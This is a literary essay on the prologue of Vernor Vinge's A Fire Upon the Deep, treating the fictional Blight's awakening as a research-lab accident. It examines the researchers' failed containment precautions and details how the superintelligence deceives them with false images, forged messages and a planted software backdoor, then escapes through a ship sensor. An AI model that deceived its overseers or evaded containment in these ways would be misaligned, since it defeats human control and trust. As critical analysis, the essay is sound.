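# The Blight's awakening in A Fire Upon the Deep, read as a research-lab accident

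## The novel, its galaxy and the people who opened the archive

*A Fire Upon the Deep* is a science-fiction novel by the American mathematician Vernor Vinge, published by Tor Books in 1992. It begins with a laboratory accident. Human researchers open an archive that has lain underground for about five billion years, follow its instructions, and revive a hostile superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human at nearly every task. The characters call it the Blight, or sometimes the Straumli Perversion, after the civilisation that sent the researchers. Writers on AI risk have since compared real AI laboratories with the one in the novel.

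Those writers also use "capabilities research" to mean work that makes AI systems more able, as distinct from work that makes them safe. "Containment" means keeping a system from affecting the outside world while people study or use it. Vinge called this "confinement" in a 1993 essay. The researchers in the novel do both at once, building better and better machines from the archive's instructions and counting on a remote site to keep any harm away from home.

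### Vinge and his book

Vinge, born in 1944, taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until he retired in 2000 to write full-time. The novella *True Names* (1981), an early picture of hackers meeting in a virtual world, established his reputation, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Vinge, Vernor* (2026). Outside fiction he is best known for popularising the technological singularity, the idea that technical progress could speed up until nobody can usefully predict what comes next. He published a paper on it, "The Coming Technological Singularity", in 1993, a year after the novel. He died on 20 March 2024.

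The novel shared the 1993 Hugo Award, science fiction's best-known prize, with Connie Willis's *Doomsday Book*. Vinge later wrote a prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), and a sequel, *The Children of the Sky* (2011). Before writing the novel, he had already written "The Blabber", a novella set after its events. Vinge recalls in *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep* (1993) that he spent the Christmas break of 1987–88 on the novella. By then he had worked out most of the universe but not the details of the novel's plot.

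### The Zones of Thought

The novel's main invention is a rule of physics that limits how well a mind can work according to where it is in the galaxy. The limits affect machine minds most. Machines think better and ships fly faster the farther they are from the galactic centre. The inhabitants distinguish four regions, the Zones of Thought, whose boundaries roughly follow the distribution of the galaxy's mass.

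The Unthinking Depths surround the galactic core, and almost no intelligence works there. In chapter 7 a trader named Pham Nuwen describes how his fleet of twenty ships strayed to the edge of this region after a thousand-year voyage that took them 250 light-years inward. The ships lost touch with one another. Sometimes the computers failed, and sometimes the crews became grossly incompetent. Nobody aboard connected this with the region they were entering. Pham guesses that by the end his own crew was "staggering around at about IQ 60", and he remembers fiddling with the life support, which is probably what killed them.

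Next comes the Slow Zone, or Slowness, where Earth lies and humanity began. People there can think normally, but nothing travels faster than light, and machines never become real minds. Vinge was less sure of this last limit than his readers tend to be. In a working note to chapter 7, he grants that a human-level machine should work in the Slow Zone, though he doubts that a civilisation there would last long enough to build one from scratch.

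The Beyond starts roughly four-fifths of the way out. Ships and messages can travel faster than light there, and automation works much better than it does below and keeps improving with height. At the bottom of the Beyond, a starship covers only one light-year a day. People from the top wear headbands that link their brains to computers, a technology that barely works lower down. Ravna Bergsndot, a young human librarian and one of the novel's main characters, reflects in chapter 7 that there is no difference in possible intelligence between people of the Beyond and the "primitives" of the Slowness.

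The Transcend lies outside the Beyond and includes most of what is farther than 40,000 light-years from the galaxy's centre, plus the dark between the galaxies. In chapter 7, Ravna thinks that one has to go there to build truly superhuman minds, although factories at the very top of the Beyond come close to being sentient. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, by contrast, describes superhuman AIs as already at work in the Beyond.

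Vinge (1992), in the *Prolog*, places the archive under the surface of a moonlike planet, the only one of a dim reddish star, "just beyond the Beyond". That is barely inside the Transcend and more than a hundred light-years from Straum, the researchers' home world. In chapter 8, Pham takes the distance for a precaution. The idea, he suggests, was to test something dangerous far from home and accept that the test site might be lost.

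Blueshell, an alien trader who has just come from Straum, explains what is wrong with this. He says ordinary caution is enough in the middle or lower Beyond, however sophisticated the threat. This is presumably because no machine there can get much cleverer than the people watching it. In the Transcend, a new device may be smarter than whoever built it. The archives of the Beyond hold countless recipes, as Vinge calls these old instructions, for taking advantage of the Transcend safely. But researchers can check a recipe properly only in the Transcend, where it becomes sentient once it runs on the hardware it describes, and can then outthink them.

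Ravna compares the peoples of the Beyond to creatures living deep in an ocean. The superior beings at the surface can fish for them or poison the upper water, but cannot effectively come down. She thinks the Zones are a natural protection, and that without them human-level minds would probably not exist. The researchers gave up that protection when they moved to the archive, before they had built anything there.

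### Powers

A superintelligence that lives in the Transcend is called a Power. Some Powers began as ordinary peoples who moved up from the Beyond and changed into something else, which the characters call Transcending. Humans can't really study them. Ravna asks how long a fish would have to study to understand human motivation, though she thinks even that comparison is flawed.

Most of what people in the Beyond know about Powers is that they don't stay in touch. Few communicate for more than five or ten years, so the staff at Relay, the communications hub where Ravna works, have nicknamed one they have known for eleven years "Old One". Of the many explanations for the silence, Ravna prefers the simplest, that intelligence goes with change. Animals change as fast as evolution allows, and a human-level people reaches the limits of its Zone within a few thousand years. In the Transcend nothing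 limits this change, and superhuman minds can arise so fast that they destroy their creators.

That is very close to the singularity, and readers have disagreed about whether the idea is in the book. In a 2011 blog post also titled *A Fire Upon The Deep*, the computer scientist John Regehr thinks the singularity plays no role in the novel. He would rather remember Vinge for his picture of computer security, in which careless networking wipes out whole civilisations. A commenter replied that the Powers are what exists after a singularity. The commenter seems right about the background, but Regehr is right about the opening chapters, where the disaster looks much more like a security failure than runaway progress.

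Ravna describes Powers as variously malevolent, playful and indifferent, but nearly all of them have better things to do than hunt lesser beings. The characters call the rare exception a perversion. A review in Strange Horizons defines perversions by their malign intent, but in chapter 8 Ravna describes a Power that victimises thinking beings in the Beyond, whatever its reasons. Her definition is more useful because it leaves open what such a mind wants.

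### The Net and its archives

Hundreds of millions of worlds in the Beyond exchange messages over the Known Net, which has existed in some form for billions of years. Its main trunks carry less data than a wrist-worn computer can on a local network, so most messages are text, which machines translate from one language to the next along the way. Regehr compares the Net to Usenet, the public discussion groups that computer users had around 1990. About two per cent of all this traffic passes through Relay, which the Vrinimi Organization, Ravna's employer, has run for fifty thousand years.

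Relay also sells access to an archive. The Beyond has thousands of these, or tens of thousands counting derelict ones. The big ones go back millions of years, and hundreds of peoples have maintained them, most of whom have died out or Transcended. Even the archive at Relay is such a jumble that its keepers have piled indexes on top of indexes. The archives contain valuable inventions, lies and traps among the trivia. Viruses from old data have jammed a planet's network so badly that its civilisation had to start again, and there have been worse disasters.

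Chapter 8 gives something like a base rate for this. Millions of peoples have tried unsolicited advice from the Net, and tens of thousands have been harmed by it, often only slightly. Taken literally, that is roughly one in a hundred. The figure is a poor guide to the risk of running old code in the Transcend, which must be much higher by Blueshell's argument. But it helps explain why digging through ancient data is a normal business in the Beyond, and why a people might think it could manage the danger.

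The rewards are also large. The Beyond's most valuable physical goods, such as sapient devices and a fabric that cancels gravity, can be made only at the top. At Sjandra Kei, the human civilisation where Ravna grew up, an academic's yearly income might buy one square metre of low-quality antigravity fabric. Peoples are always migrating upward for rewards like these, and Ravna remarks that civilisations up there don't last long.

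### Straumli Realm

Humans are a minor species in the novel's galaxy, and Ravna is the only human on Relay's staff. Every human in the Beyond descends from one colony, Nyjora, which fell back to a medieval level before its people left the Slowness. Straumli Realm, the first colony that Sjandra Kei founded in the High Beyond, is young, ambitious and close to the Transcend. It lies thousands of light-years from the parent worlds.

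Straumli Realm sent a small group of what Vinge calls "archaeologist programmers", people who dig through ruined software for a living, to the archive. They brought their families, set up a school, and kept an armed frigate and a cargo ship on the landing field. They called their settlement the High Lab. They hoped to make the Realm rich and believed that they were being careful. A 2003 review on Slashdot, a technology news site, calls the expedition incautious. In the novel, Ravna judges it much more harshly, but Blueshell replies that at least a few of the researchers were less careless than she supposes.

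### The plot in brief

The awakening takes up only the prologue. As the Blight nears the flowering, the moment at which it stops hiding and expands with its full abilities, some of the researchers flee in two ships. One explodes. The other escapes with a couple named Olnsdot, many children in frozen sleep and, hidden aboard, Countermeasure, an ancient enemy of the Blight from the same archive. It lands near the bottom of the Beyond on a planet of doglike creatures, the Tines, whose packs each form a single mind and whose technology is medieval. One faction of Tines kills the parents, and the two Olnsdot children who are awake end up on opposite sides of a local war. Meanwhile the Blight takes over Straumli Realm, spreads through the High Beyond, and destroys both Relay and Old One. Ravna gets away with Blueshell, his mate Greenstalk and Pham Nuwen, whom Old One had rebuilt from a wreck to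 serve as its agent. Three fleets, one of them the Blight's, follow them down towards the Tines' planet. There Pham sets off Countermeasure, which pushes the Slow Zone outward over thousands of light-years and leaves the Blight in a region where it can't exist. Using it kills Pham, ruins thousands of civilisations that depended on the physics of the Beyond, and kills trillions.

### Two versions of the text

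The novel exists as an ordinary printed book and as an annotated electronic edition. ClariNet, an early internet publisher, first issued the annotated edition in 1993 on a CD-ROM with that year's other Hugo nominees, and it was later sold as an e-book. It contains the whole novel plus the notes Vinge typed into his manuscript while writing. He began each line of notes with a character that kept it from printing, and he gave many of them searchable tags: PRB for a problem, INCON for a possible inconsistency, CHRON for a timestamp. The notes made up about a quarter of the manuscript file. Some are exchanges with people who read his drafts. One reader wanted "instructions" in place of "recipes" in the prologue, and the reply in the notes is "NO".

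The notes are the best evidence of how Vinge developed the accident, but they need to be read with care. Regehr counted about 1,500 of them and thought that perhaps a tenth were interesting; many apply to abandoned drafts or were too terse for him to understand. Vinge himself calls the notes cryptic, repetitive and inconsistent, and admits that he never rechecked the arithmetic. He also calls them tentative, because later books in the series may contradict them, and warns that readers can go astray over problems he had already solved. Some notes preserve passages that he cut, which may contradict the finished story. Vinge used precise dates so that he could track events with calendar software. He put the birth of the Blight at midnight on 23 June 15988, but kept that date out of the novel.

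Where a note and the printed novel disagree, the novel takes precedence. The notes are still good evidence of what Vinge considered and dropped. The largest change was to the accident itself. In his earliest draft, Straumli Realm was an empire that deliberately unleashed the Blight in a desperate effort to avoid losing a war.

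## From act of war to accident: why High Lab was built and what precautions it took

Vinge wrote the war draft between the summers of 1988 and 1989, during a year's leave from teaching. In that draft, Ravna is a secret agent working against Straumli Realm. After the Realm releases the Blight, she flees to Relay and takes on a humanoid from the Vrinimi Organization, named Yrdnalf Scrubscooey, to help her find the refugees from the High Lab. The lab and its refugees were therefore already in the story, and Vinge later changed how the Blight got loose.

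Vinge had written as far as the destruction of Relay when he decided that this version was "unacceptably weak". His stated reasons for starting again are all about storytelling. The chapters on the Tines' planet had gone smoothly, but Ravna's had not. Making her an employee of Vrinimi let him explain the background more easily, and Pham gave him a character who had seen the Slow Zone and the Depths for himself. Vinge doesn't say that he wanted to write about a research accident, so his account doesn't support reading that purpose into the change, however much later readers have cared about the prologue. He may have used the accident simply because he needed something to replace the war.

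According to Vinge, only fleeting references to the warlike realm survive in his notes. Chapter 8 of the printed book may contain another leftover from the war draft. Blueshell recalls that certain officers of the Crypto Authority on Straum changed right after "the Straumli victory", and nothing in the chapter explains what the Straumers had won. He could mean the lab's apparent success, in which case the phrase is unrelated to that draft.

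### Vinge's notes on motive

In the draft, the Realm did something wrong before anything went wrong. Nobody at the published High Lab means any harm, and Vinge saw a difficulty in that. "I don't want to downput wealth seeking", he wrote in an undated note to the prologue, adding that the war version had at least been morally improper. (The 2002 e-book edition has "war version draft", which makes it clear that he meant the abandoned one.)

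Vinge seems to have worried about the moral readers would draw. If the catastrophe follows from people hoping to get rich, rather than from a crime such as an act of war, a reader may decide that the book condemns getting rich. On 10 June 1991 he added that he had "blunted" the passage, in a way he found mildly repugnant.

Neither annotated edition preserves the wording that Vinge toned down. His notes to the prologue usually stand just before the passage they concern, and this one stands before the paragraph in which the building begins, which ends with the thought that Straum will be famous for this. Vinge may have replaced money with fame there, but he didn't remove the profit motive, since two paragraphs earlier the researchers still hope to make the Realm rich. He may only have cut some remark about greed. He doesn't explain what he found repugnant about the change. Perhaps he resented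 having to soften a motive that he thought respectable.

Two days later Vinge was working on the scene in chapter 8 where Pham asks how the Straumers could have fallen for the trick. A note there includes the line "Damn, it was so much horror for so little reason." Vinge tagged it as a fragment, his label for text he had cut or not yet found a place for. It reads like something a character might say, but it also describes how the plot had changed. In the new version, which Vinge kept, the reason for the catastrophe was a secret or two instead of a war.

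The joke about the mummy's curse began as a possible title for the prologue, "The Curse of the Mummy's Tomb". Vinge dropped the title and gave the joke to the researchers, who laugh at this comic image from humanity's distant past but still resolve to be cautious. So they have thought of the danger, but in the form of an old horror story that doesn't fit their situation. A mummy's curse strikes whoever breaks the seal, while the harm at the High Lab came only from what the researchers built afterwards.

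The request to replace "recipes" with "instructions" is marked "jrf2", which almost certainly refers to James R. Frenkel, the novel's editor at Tor. Vinge says his consultants' comments normally begin with their initials, and Frenkel is the only person in the book's acknowledgements whose initials fit. In another note Vinge addresses "Jim" about a minor character's background, and a comment from "jrf" about the same character follows. The "2" probably marks a second reading of the manuscript, because in one exchange "jrf" demands a definition of a Power, Vinge answers that he has now supplied one, and "jrf2" replies "ok".

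The editor's note on "recipes" was an ordinary query about a word. According to Vinge's list of tags, his reply, "NO", meant only that he didn't follow the suggestion, though it looks like an emphatic refusal. He records no reason. He may have avoided "instructions" because it can also mean the commands a processor carries out by itself, whereas a recipe needs a cook. He may also have wanted consistency, since Blueshell and Ravna both talk about recipes in chapter 8. Whatever his reason, "recipes" implies people who follow them.

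In a 2011 Publishers Weekly interview, *After Singularity, Chop Wood, Carry Water*, Vinge connected notes like these with almost all his detailed analysis, background work and plotting, and said he was by then writing even more of them than he had for this novel. They are poor evidence of any message, however, and he revised them in 1993 to make them easier to follow, so some of the wording may be later than the dates suggest. None of the notes to the prologue mentions a real laboratory or real research. His 1993 essay on the singularity is a better place to start for anyone who wants to argue that he meant the High Lab as a warning to AI researchers.

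### What the researchers came for

In the published prologue (Vinge 1992), the expedition's aims are modest. The researchers plan to write their own protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data, so that their machines can read the archive. They will skim the top, work out where and when the archive came from, learn a secret or two, and then sell the location. They never plan to build a superintelligence, or even to understand most of what they have found.

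The researchers intended to look, pick and choose, and they behave more like antiquities dealers than like scholars who must know everything. SuperSummary's study guide to the novel therefore describes their aims badly when it blames the Blight on "intellectual hubris" and an indiscriminate pursuit of knowledge. The guide also says they hoped their civilisation would one day Transcend, which the prologue doesn't mention. "Hubris" works better if it just means overconfidence. The narrator keeps slipping into the researchers' own reassurances that the project "should be safe" and the new network is "surely safe", but nobody gives much of a reason for either.

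The plan to sell probably made things worse, although Vinge doesn't draw this conclusion. A secret location is worth money only while few people know it, so the researchers had a motive not to ask for outside help. They could have sought it from experts in Applied Theology, the discipline that studies Powers. Ravna reckons that perhaps a third of the field is about how to work near Powers and survive. But the lab kept its find so quiet that even after Straum has fallen, she isn't sure it was an archive.

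It is also hard to tell exactly what the researchers had. Vinge describes a network of passages and, far below them, a single room filled with black, where the data has survived undamaged. matt.sh's *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep*, by a long-time reader of the novel, asks whether this resembled a giant storage drive with an ancient format to decipher, or a whole facility with objects to dig up as well as data. The answer would matter for Countermeasure, which may have lain there as a physical object or only as a design. It matters less for the Blight, because both the prologue and chapter 8 describe it as something the researchers made by following recipes.

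### A year of building by recipe

The researchers start by connecting their own computers to the archive and reading it, which turns out to be easy. Vinge calls the archive "a friendly place", with hierarchies of translation keys. Each key explains an unknown notation in terms of a known one. A hierarchy can start from something that any technical civilisation would recognise, and each level then makes the next one readable.

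The keys' readability is no evidence of good intent, though the researchers take it as a good sign. Honest librarians who wanted to help a distant stranger would write readable keys, but so would anyone who wanted the stranger to build something. Vinge writes that the keys "led them along".

In describing the construction, Vinge writes that the archive "informed the automation". He explains in a note to the prologue that "system" already has too many meanings in a story full of planetary and star systems, so he settled on "automation" as a very general term. In the prologue it covers both the harmless computers that the researchers brought from Straum and whatever the Transcend makes possible, "something more, far more, than human". Because one word covers both, a reader can easily miss how much the automation changes when it takes in the archive's data.

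It is also unclear who is doing the work by this stage. Vinge describes data structures, recipes and a new local network without mentioning who builds them. The researchers may have followed each recipe by hand, or let their computers do it and looked at the results. The network is faster than anything on Straum. The researchers then add more nodes (individual machines) and use other recipes to modify the existing ones.

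If a researcher built a machine from one recipe and studied it for a month, the findings would no longer describe the machine once a second recipe had altered it. Vinge doesn't say how often this happened or whether anyone kept track, but over a year of additions and modifications, the lab's knowledge of its own equipment must have fallen behind.

After six months to a year, the programs running on the network were too complex for the computers that the researchers had brought with them. Those computers became front ends, the part of a system that people look at and type into while another machine does the work. The staff still had familiar screens from home, but what they saw there came from machines that they had not designed and could not follow, much as an engineer today may approve code that an AI system wrote and nobody has read closely. They had come to skim the top, but they went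 much further. Some weeks before the end, they also started "ego-level programs", which included running copies of two of the staff.

By then the network has transcended, "almost without the humans realizing". In chapter 8, Ravna guesses from a hundred similar cases that the researchers could make some sense of each step in the recipe and could tell where the takeoff would come, and that the early machines were better than anything in the Beyond and apparently well behaved. She is right about the steps and the good behaviour, but in the prologue nobody notices a takeoff point. Someone who understood the recipe might have been able to find one in it. To the people at the lab, the step that produced a Power seems to have looked much like the step before it, one more improvement to a network that had been improving all year.

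### The precautions

The researchers took precautions, each for a sensible reason. Vinge never lists them in one place, but the prologue and chapter 8 give enough detail to piece them together.

| Precaution | Why the researchers trusted it | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Remote site | The lab lay more than a hundred light-years from Straum, so an accident would destroy only the lab. | Distance protects against an explosion, but a superintelligence can build its own ships and transmitters. The remote site was also in the Transcend, where such a mind could live. |
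| Their own automation | They had brought it from home and believed it was clean. | They connected it to the archive and ended up using it as a front end for machines built from the recipes. |
| No link to the Known Net | No Power could reach in and take what they had found. | It guarded the lab against thieves. The danger was already inside, and messages from home still came in. |
| Slow pace | A stay of one to five years left time to write protocols by hand and find out where the archive came from. | The recipes did the difficult work, so building ran ahead of understanding. In its last seconds of growth the Blight changed more than a human civilisation does in ten thousand years. |
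| An archive believed inert | It was not alive and ran no programs of its own. | It held recipes, and the researchers supplied the machines to run them. |

The missing Net link is the oddest of these precautions, because it was hardly a safety measure. The researchers considered building a link but thought it "chancier" than selling the location, since some Power in the Transcend might notice and grab the find. Nothing in the prologue suggests that they also meant to protect the galaxy from the archive, although staying offline would have done that up to a point. This made the precaution fragile, because if they had found a secure way to keep Powers out, they would have had no reason left to stay offline.

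The High Lab was remote, but the people there did not seriously expect to lose it, or they would not have raised their children there. In chapter 8, Pham advises anyone testing old data to "be prepared for local disasters", but the lab was a settlement with a school and was not prepared for one. SuperSummary's guide counts more than 300 children in frozen sleep on the ship that escaped, and Vinge says that almost half of the people at the lab were aboard the two ships, which together imply a population of well over 600.

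The long stay and isolation at High Lab look like precautions, but they also solved a plotting problem. Vinge needed the children for the plot on the Tines' planet, and he worried that readers wouldn't believe they would be at the lab. In a note to chapter 8, he proposes to make their presence less improbable by having the lab strongly isolated for a long time. The stay and the isolation are still real within the novel, but their use in the plot is a reason not to treat every feature of the lab as Vinge's considered view of how a careful laboratory would behave.

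The slow pace might have been the best of the five precautions if the researchers had kept to their plan. Writing the protocols by hand would have forced them to understand each exchange between their computers and the archive before it took place. Finding out who had made the archive, and what had happened to its makers, might have warned them off. The prologue never mentions that they found out. It describes a year of building, with keys and recipes that spared them most of the work of understanding. They took about as long as they had planned, but they didn't spend the time on the work that was supposed to make the slow pace useful.

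In chapter 8, Pham assumes one more safeguard. He says almost everything in the Transcend has been tried before, so the Straumers were presumably repeating an old experiment and could have stopped as soon as it deviated from the records. This is a good rule when the records come from an independent source. But the High Lab's archive had been off the Net for about five billion years, and Vinge mentions no other account of what it contained. If the researchers compared their results with a record, it was probably the archive's own, and a match would only have meant that they were building what the recipe's maker intended.

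### Mistaking a recipe for a harmless object

All five precautions depend to some extent on the last row of the table, the belief that the archive was inert. The prologue briefly gives the researchers' reasoning that the library "wasn't a living creature" and had no automation of its own. In full, the argument is that a stored file does nothing, the archive consists of stored files, and so it can't do anything to the people who study it.

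The premises are close to true, and they stayed true for the whole year. As far as the prologue tells us, the archive never acts. But the conclusion applies only to people who leave the files as files. Once somebody builds the machine that a file describes and switches it on, safety depends on what the machine does, however long the file had been lying still. The researchers treated evidence about the archive, including its five billion years of inactivity, as evidence about the things they were making from it.

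In programming, to "instantiate" something is to create a running copy of it from a stored definition. A message on the Net later in the novel uses this word for what the humans did. The message also includes a guess that long ago somebody defeated an earlier Blight, destroyed every known copy of its recipe and sent out a defence in enormous numbers. But the defence may have had nothing to act on if it reached an archive where the Blight was not running. If that guess is right, the Blight's ancient enemies, like the High Lab, had trouble with the distinction between a running program and a stored one, because they could deal with the running Blight but its stored recipe survived.

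Stored text can, however, have effects without any machine, through the people who read it. Ravna says the archives hold nothing sentient but do hold things that could become sentient if some naive young race believes their promises. On her account, documentation that claimed miracles tricked the Straumers. The translation keys and useful early results would then be part of how the recipe worked, because it worked only if someone wanted to continue. The researchers asked whether the library contained anything that could act on its own, when it would have been more useful to ask what it was likely to lead them to do.

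The researchers could not check the recipes just by reading them, because the machines they described were beyond anything the researchers' own computers could model. Blueshell's argument also rules out testing them in the safety of the Middle Beyond. That left trying the pieces one at a time on site, which is roughly what the lab did, and every piece worked. But the early pieces of a recipe with a hidden purpose would also work well, so these successes, like the friendly keys, would have looked the same whether or not the whole was safe.

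An essay at matt.sh says the Straumers made a rookie move by letting the archive tell them how to activate it. The criticism is fair, but it makes the mistake sound more unusual than it was, because using old recipes is normal in the Beyond and usually harmless. Ravna describes the disaster as a classic case of balancing risks and choosing wrong, and her angrier phrase, "bad luck and criminal incompetence", still puts half the blame on luck. Unlike most users of old recipes, the High Lab ran an unknown one in the one region where the result could be cleverer than its makers, and took the archive's stillness as a reason to think this was safe.

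The researchers also had a less dangerous way to get what they came for. They always meant to sell the location eventually, and they could have done so in the first week, before they built anything. They would have got a lower price without a secret or two to show a buyer, and the danger would have passed to the buyer, who might have followed the same recipes.

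## How the Blight deceived its makers, and how it was deceived

By the time the High Lab's network transcended, the researchers could no longer follow what ran on it. Vinge describes processes that mostly lacked self-awareness and worked better without it. The Blight took shape among them. The prologue calls it "the evil", "the overness" and, towards the end, "the newborn", but never "the Blight". When two other programs on the network talked about it in secret, the researchers had been building for about a year and the Blight was "barely three days old".

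### The order of events

The prologue moves between viewpoints and mentions times in passing. This table lists them in order, counting back from the ships' escape.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About a year before | The researchers start building from the recipes. |
| About six months before | The last supply ship calls. The archive had suggested doing without resupply as a safety precaution. |
| Some weeks before | The researchers start the ego-level programs, including copies of Sjana and Arne Olsndot. |
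| Several days before | The Blight comes into being. Three days later, the two copies discuss it while the real Sjana and Arne meet in an abandoned tunnel. |
| The last days | The staff put the children into coldsleep aboard the container ship and refit the frigate. |
| A hundred hours before | According to the lab's inventory, someone loads a quantum data container onto the frigate. |
| The last hour | The Blight is less than an hour from the flowering it has planned. |
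| The last seconds | With both ships already in flight, the Blight finds the inventory record and flowers early. The frigate blows up and the container ship jumps away. |
| The next minutes and hours | The Blight builds transmitters and ships. |

The Blight was already three days old when the copies talked, and more days passed after that. So whoever loaded the container a hundred hours before the end did it while the Blight was running and watching the lab.

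Vinge himself was unsure of some of these times. On 10 June 1991 he tagged the six months for checking. According to an undated note at the head of the prologue, the refugee ship in this version leaves "at the time of the Blight's birth", which is true only if "birth" means the flowering. The date Vinge gave for the birth, midnight on 23 June 15988, is therefore probably the date of the escape.

Most of the lab's adults must have stayed behind, although some summaries of the novel say that the frigate carried most of them. The prologue puts almost half of the lab's people on the two ships. In chapter 1, Vinge puts 309 children in coldsleep on the container ship, "all the kids" except Johanna and Jefri Olsndot, who were aboard with their parents. That makes at least 313 people on the container ship. If no children stayed behind, the adults left at the lab outnumbered everyone on both ships,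 so over 313 more adults stayed than left on the frigate. The frigate was supposed to bring every adult who could get away to a meeting point in space, but most either couldn't get away or never heard about the plan.

### How the Blight misled the researchers

The deception began before the Blight existed. Early on, the archive suggested that the lab do without supply ships, and the researchers took this as sensible caution. One of the copies calls it "a ruse to enable the Trap". Vinge doesn't explain how it helped, but a supply ship would have brought people who hadn't spent months among the new machines and who could have carried news home without the lab's transmitters. The advice also fit the researchers' existing fear that some Power would notice their find, and it was much less likely to make anyone suspicious than encouragement to take risks would have been.

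Once the Blight was running, it could lie directly. The lab's original computers were only front ends, so everything a researcher saw on a screen came through machines that the Blight controlled. One of the copies expects it to feed the humans lies "on every camera, in every message from home" until it is ready. The false messages were probably worse than the false pictures. A researcher who distrusted a camera could walk over and look, but without supply ships the lab had no other source of news from Straum, and the Blight could have forged the reply if someone had written home for advice.

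Sjana, a popular writer and archaeologist, and Arne, a trader, did suspect something. They met in an old tunnel without air or light, far from the lab's equipment, and talked with their helmets touching so that sound would carry between them without a radio that others could overhear. This would have worked against an ordinary eavesdropper. But the two copies could see them through the network, and assumed that the dust on the tunnel floor was relaying every word to the Blight.

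The Blight may have done more than eavesdrop. In chapter 1, Johanna remembers "quietly scary things" towards the end, including people who were no longer quite the same. The chapter doesn't explain the change in them, but it suggests the Blight had begun to alter some of the staff as well as what they saw.

In the last few days, the Blight deceived the humans mostly by leaving them alone. The staff listed the packing of the children as "preparations for departure" in their planning software and refitted the frigate behind what Vinge calls "a mask of transparent lies". The Blight saw through this but let them carry on, because it wasn't ready and still had some use for them, which Vinge never specifies. Interfering would have shown them that it was watching. It also had less reason to worry than they supposed, since it had already planted a backdoor in the frigate's software.

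The researchers thought they were fooling the Blight, while it pretended not to notice. But it seems to have been too satisfied with its explanation for the loading and refitting. It correctly saw frightened people trying to save their children, and it didn't consider whether the same work could hide anything else.

### The two ghosts and the blind spots

Vinge calls the copies of Sjana and Arne ghosts. They are a few weeks old, so they were on the network before the Blight was. In the prologue, the researchers start the programs, and the ghosts remember having been copies of two people. This doesn't support the essay at matt.sh, which describes the ghosts as two pieces that split off from the process that was waking the Blight.

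The ghosts survive by staying small and separate. Only "a thread" connects them, hardly wider than ordinary conversation between two humans. A fuller connection would presumably let them dissolve into the network, but the thin one forces each to be conscious on its own, which gives them some distance from the overness. They drift from machine to machine and look out through the cameras on the landing field. On some machines they shrink so far that they almost remember being human. When the overness passes across the machines they are using, their thoughts stop until it has gone.

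The more hopeful ghost takes their survival as evidence that something is hindering the Blight. Its reasoning, filled out a little, is that a mind far greater than any human's, hunting on its own network, ought to find two human-sized programs easily, yet it hasn't. The researchers couldn't have arranged the interference, so it probably came from the archive, and its source might be a second evil or "an antidote". The other ghost objects that the Blight is only three days old. This is reasonable, since such a young mind might not have got round to them yet. But the narrator partly supports the hopeful ghost, noting that the overness was missing some things and misinterpreting others.

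After the escape, the Blight inspects itself and discovers blind spots, "carefully installed from the beginning, and not by the humans". The High Lab had produced both the Blight and the "poison" that had once destroyed it. According to the matt.sh reading, Countermeasure surrounded itself with a bubble that the Blight couldn't see into. The prologue's wording suggests instead that the defect was in the Blight, which could remove the blind spots once it knew what to look for. Presumably whoever made Countermeasure also tampered with the recipes. If so, the Blight was in much the same position as the researchers, because it was built from the archive's instructions and hadn't checked everything they did.

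The ghosts make a plan that Vinge calls "a deception" but doesn't describe, except to say that it was worthless unless they could separately get word to the outside. Chapter 1 suggests how they might have done this. On the container ship, Sjana speaks of "the dreams ... the directions we had" and believes the ship is somehow carrying the answer to the evil they started. Near the end of the novel, Pham speaks of "the ghosts in Countermeasure" and names them as Arne and Sjana. So the ghosts probably left the lab inside Countermeasure. They may also have sent the dreams, although these passages don't confirm it.

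### The inventory record

In its last seconds before the flowering, the Blight felt that something was missing. It could sense all its old abilities waiting, but the recipes should have contained "a little bit more", perhaps something it had learned in its fall or its enemies had left. It searched the archive and found gaps and damaged checksums. A checksum is a number calculated from data, and if the same calculation later gives a different number, the data has changed. Vinge adds that some of the damage was due to age, which implies that the rest had another cause.

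After the two ships had lifted off, the Blight's "paranoid inclinations", working below the level of its main consciousness, searched the humans' databases just to be sure. The lab's oldest network was so slow that the search took thousands of microseconds, which the Blight resented. There it found the entry for one quantum data container aboard the frigate. The archive stored its information "at the quantum density", so a container like that could have held part of the archive.

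The entry had been there for four days. The Blight may have ignored it as trivial, but the blind spots are a better explanation, because it later concluded that mere humans could not have fooled it. It now gave up the orderly flowering it had planned. It no longer needed the people still at the lab, who had only a moment to look at their displays and realise they had been right to be afraid.

### Ten thousand years in ten seconds

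Vinge describes the speed of the flowering: "Five seconds, ten seconds, more change than ten thousand years of a human civilization." Ten thousand years is about 3.2 × 10^11 seconds, so that much change in ten seconds would be about thirty billion times faster than in a human civilization. Five seconds would double that factor, and "more change" makes both figures minimums. At the ten-second rate, the Blight went through at least a thousand years of change every second.

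The factor compares two rates of change, but Vinge doesn't define change. It doesn't measure intelligence, because a mind could change very quickly without ever thinking better than a human. It doesn't measure the Blight's speed of thought either. Vinge mentions "a billion trillion constructions", or 10^21, and that many small machines working at once could produce the change even if none of them was especially fast.

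The rate of a thousand years of change per second also doesn't apply to large engineering jobs. An hour at that rate would contain 3.6 million years of change, yet the Blight then needs "minutes and hours" to build communications systems and ships. Vinge calls this an enormous stretch of time.

Two other sentences describe how the Blight experienced time. In its last days, each hour was longer for it than all the time before, and by the end, each second was as long as all the time before. If each hour contains as much experience as everything earlier, the total doubles every hour. Once the same is true of each second, the total doubles every second. Exponential growth has a fixed doubling time, so this is faster than exponential. Vinge may have meant these descriptions only as figures of speech, but they are the closest the prologue comes to the runaway progress of the singularity.

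### The loss of the frigate

After the flowering, the frigate needed three more seconds before its first faster-than-light jump. The Blight had no weapons on the ground, only a communications laser too weak to melt steel at that distance, so it used the laser to break into the ship's computers.

The crew had expected something like this. They ignored the laser when it touched their receiver, and they had shut down most of the thousands of sensors on the hull, believing they would be safe if they didn't look. But the laser hit a sensor that reported faults in the ultradrive, the ship's faster-than-light engine. The ship needed that sensor in order to jump. The laser triggered it to send an interrupt, a signal that makes a computer stop what it is doing and run a short program to handle the event. That program received more light from the laser and let the Blight in through the backdoor.

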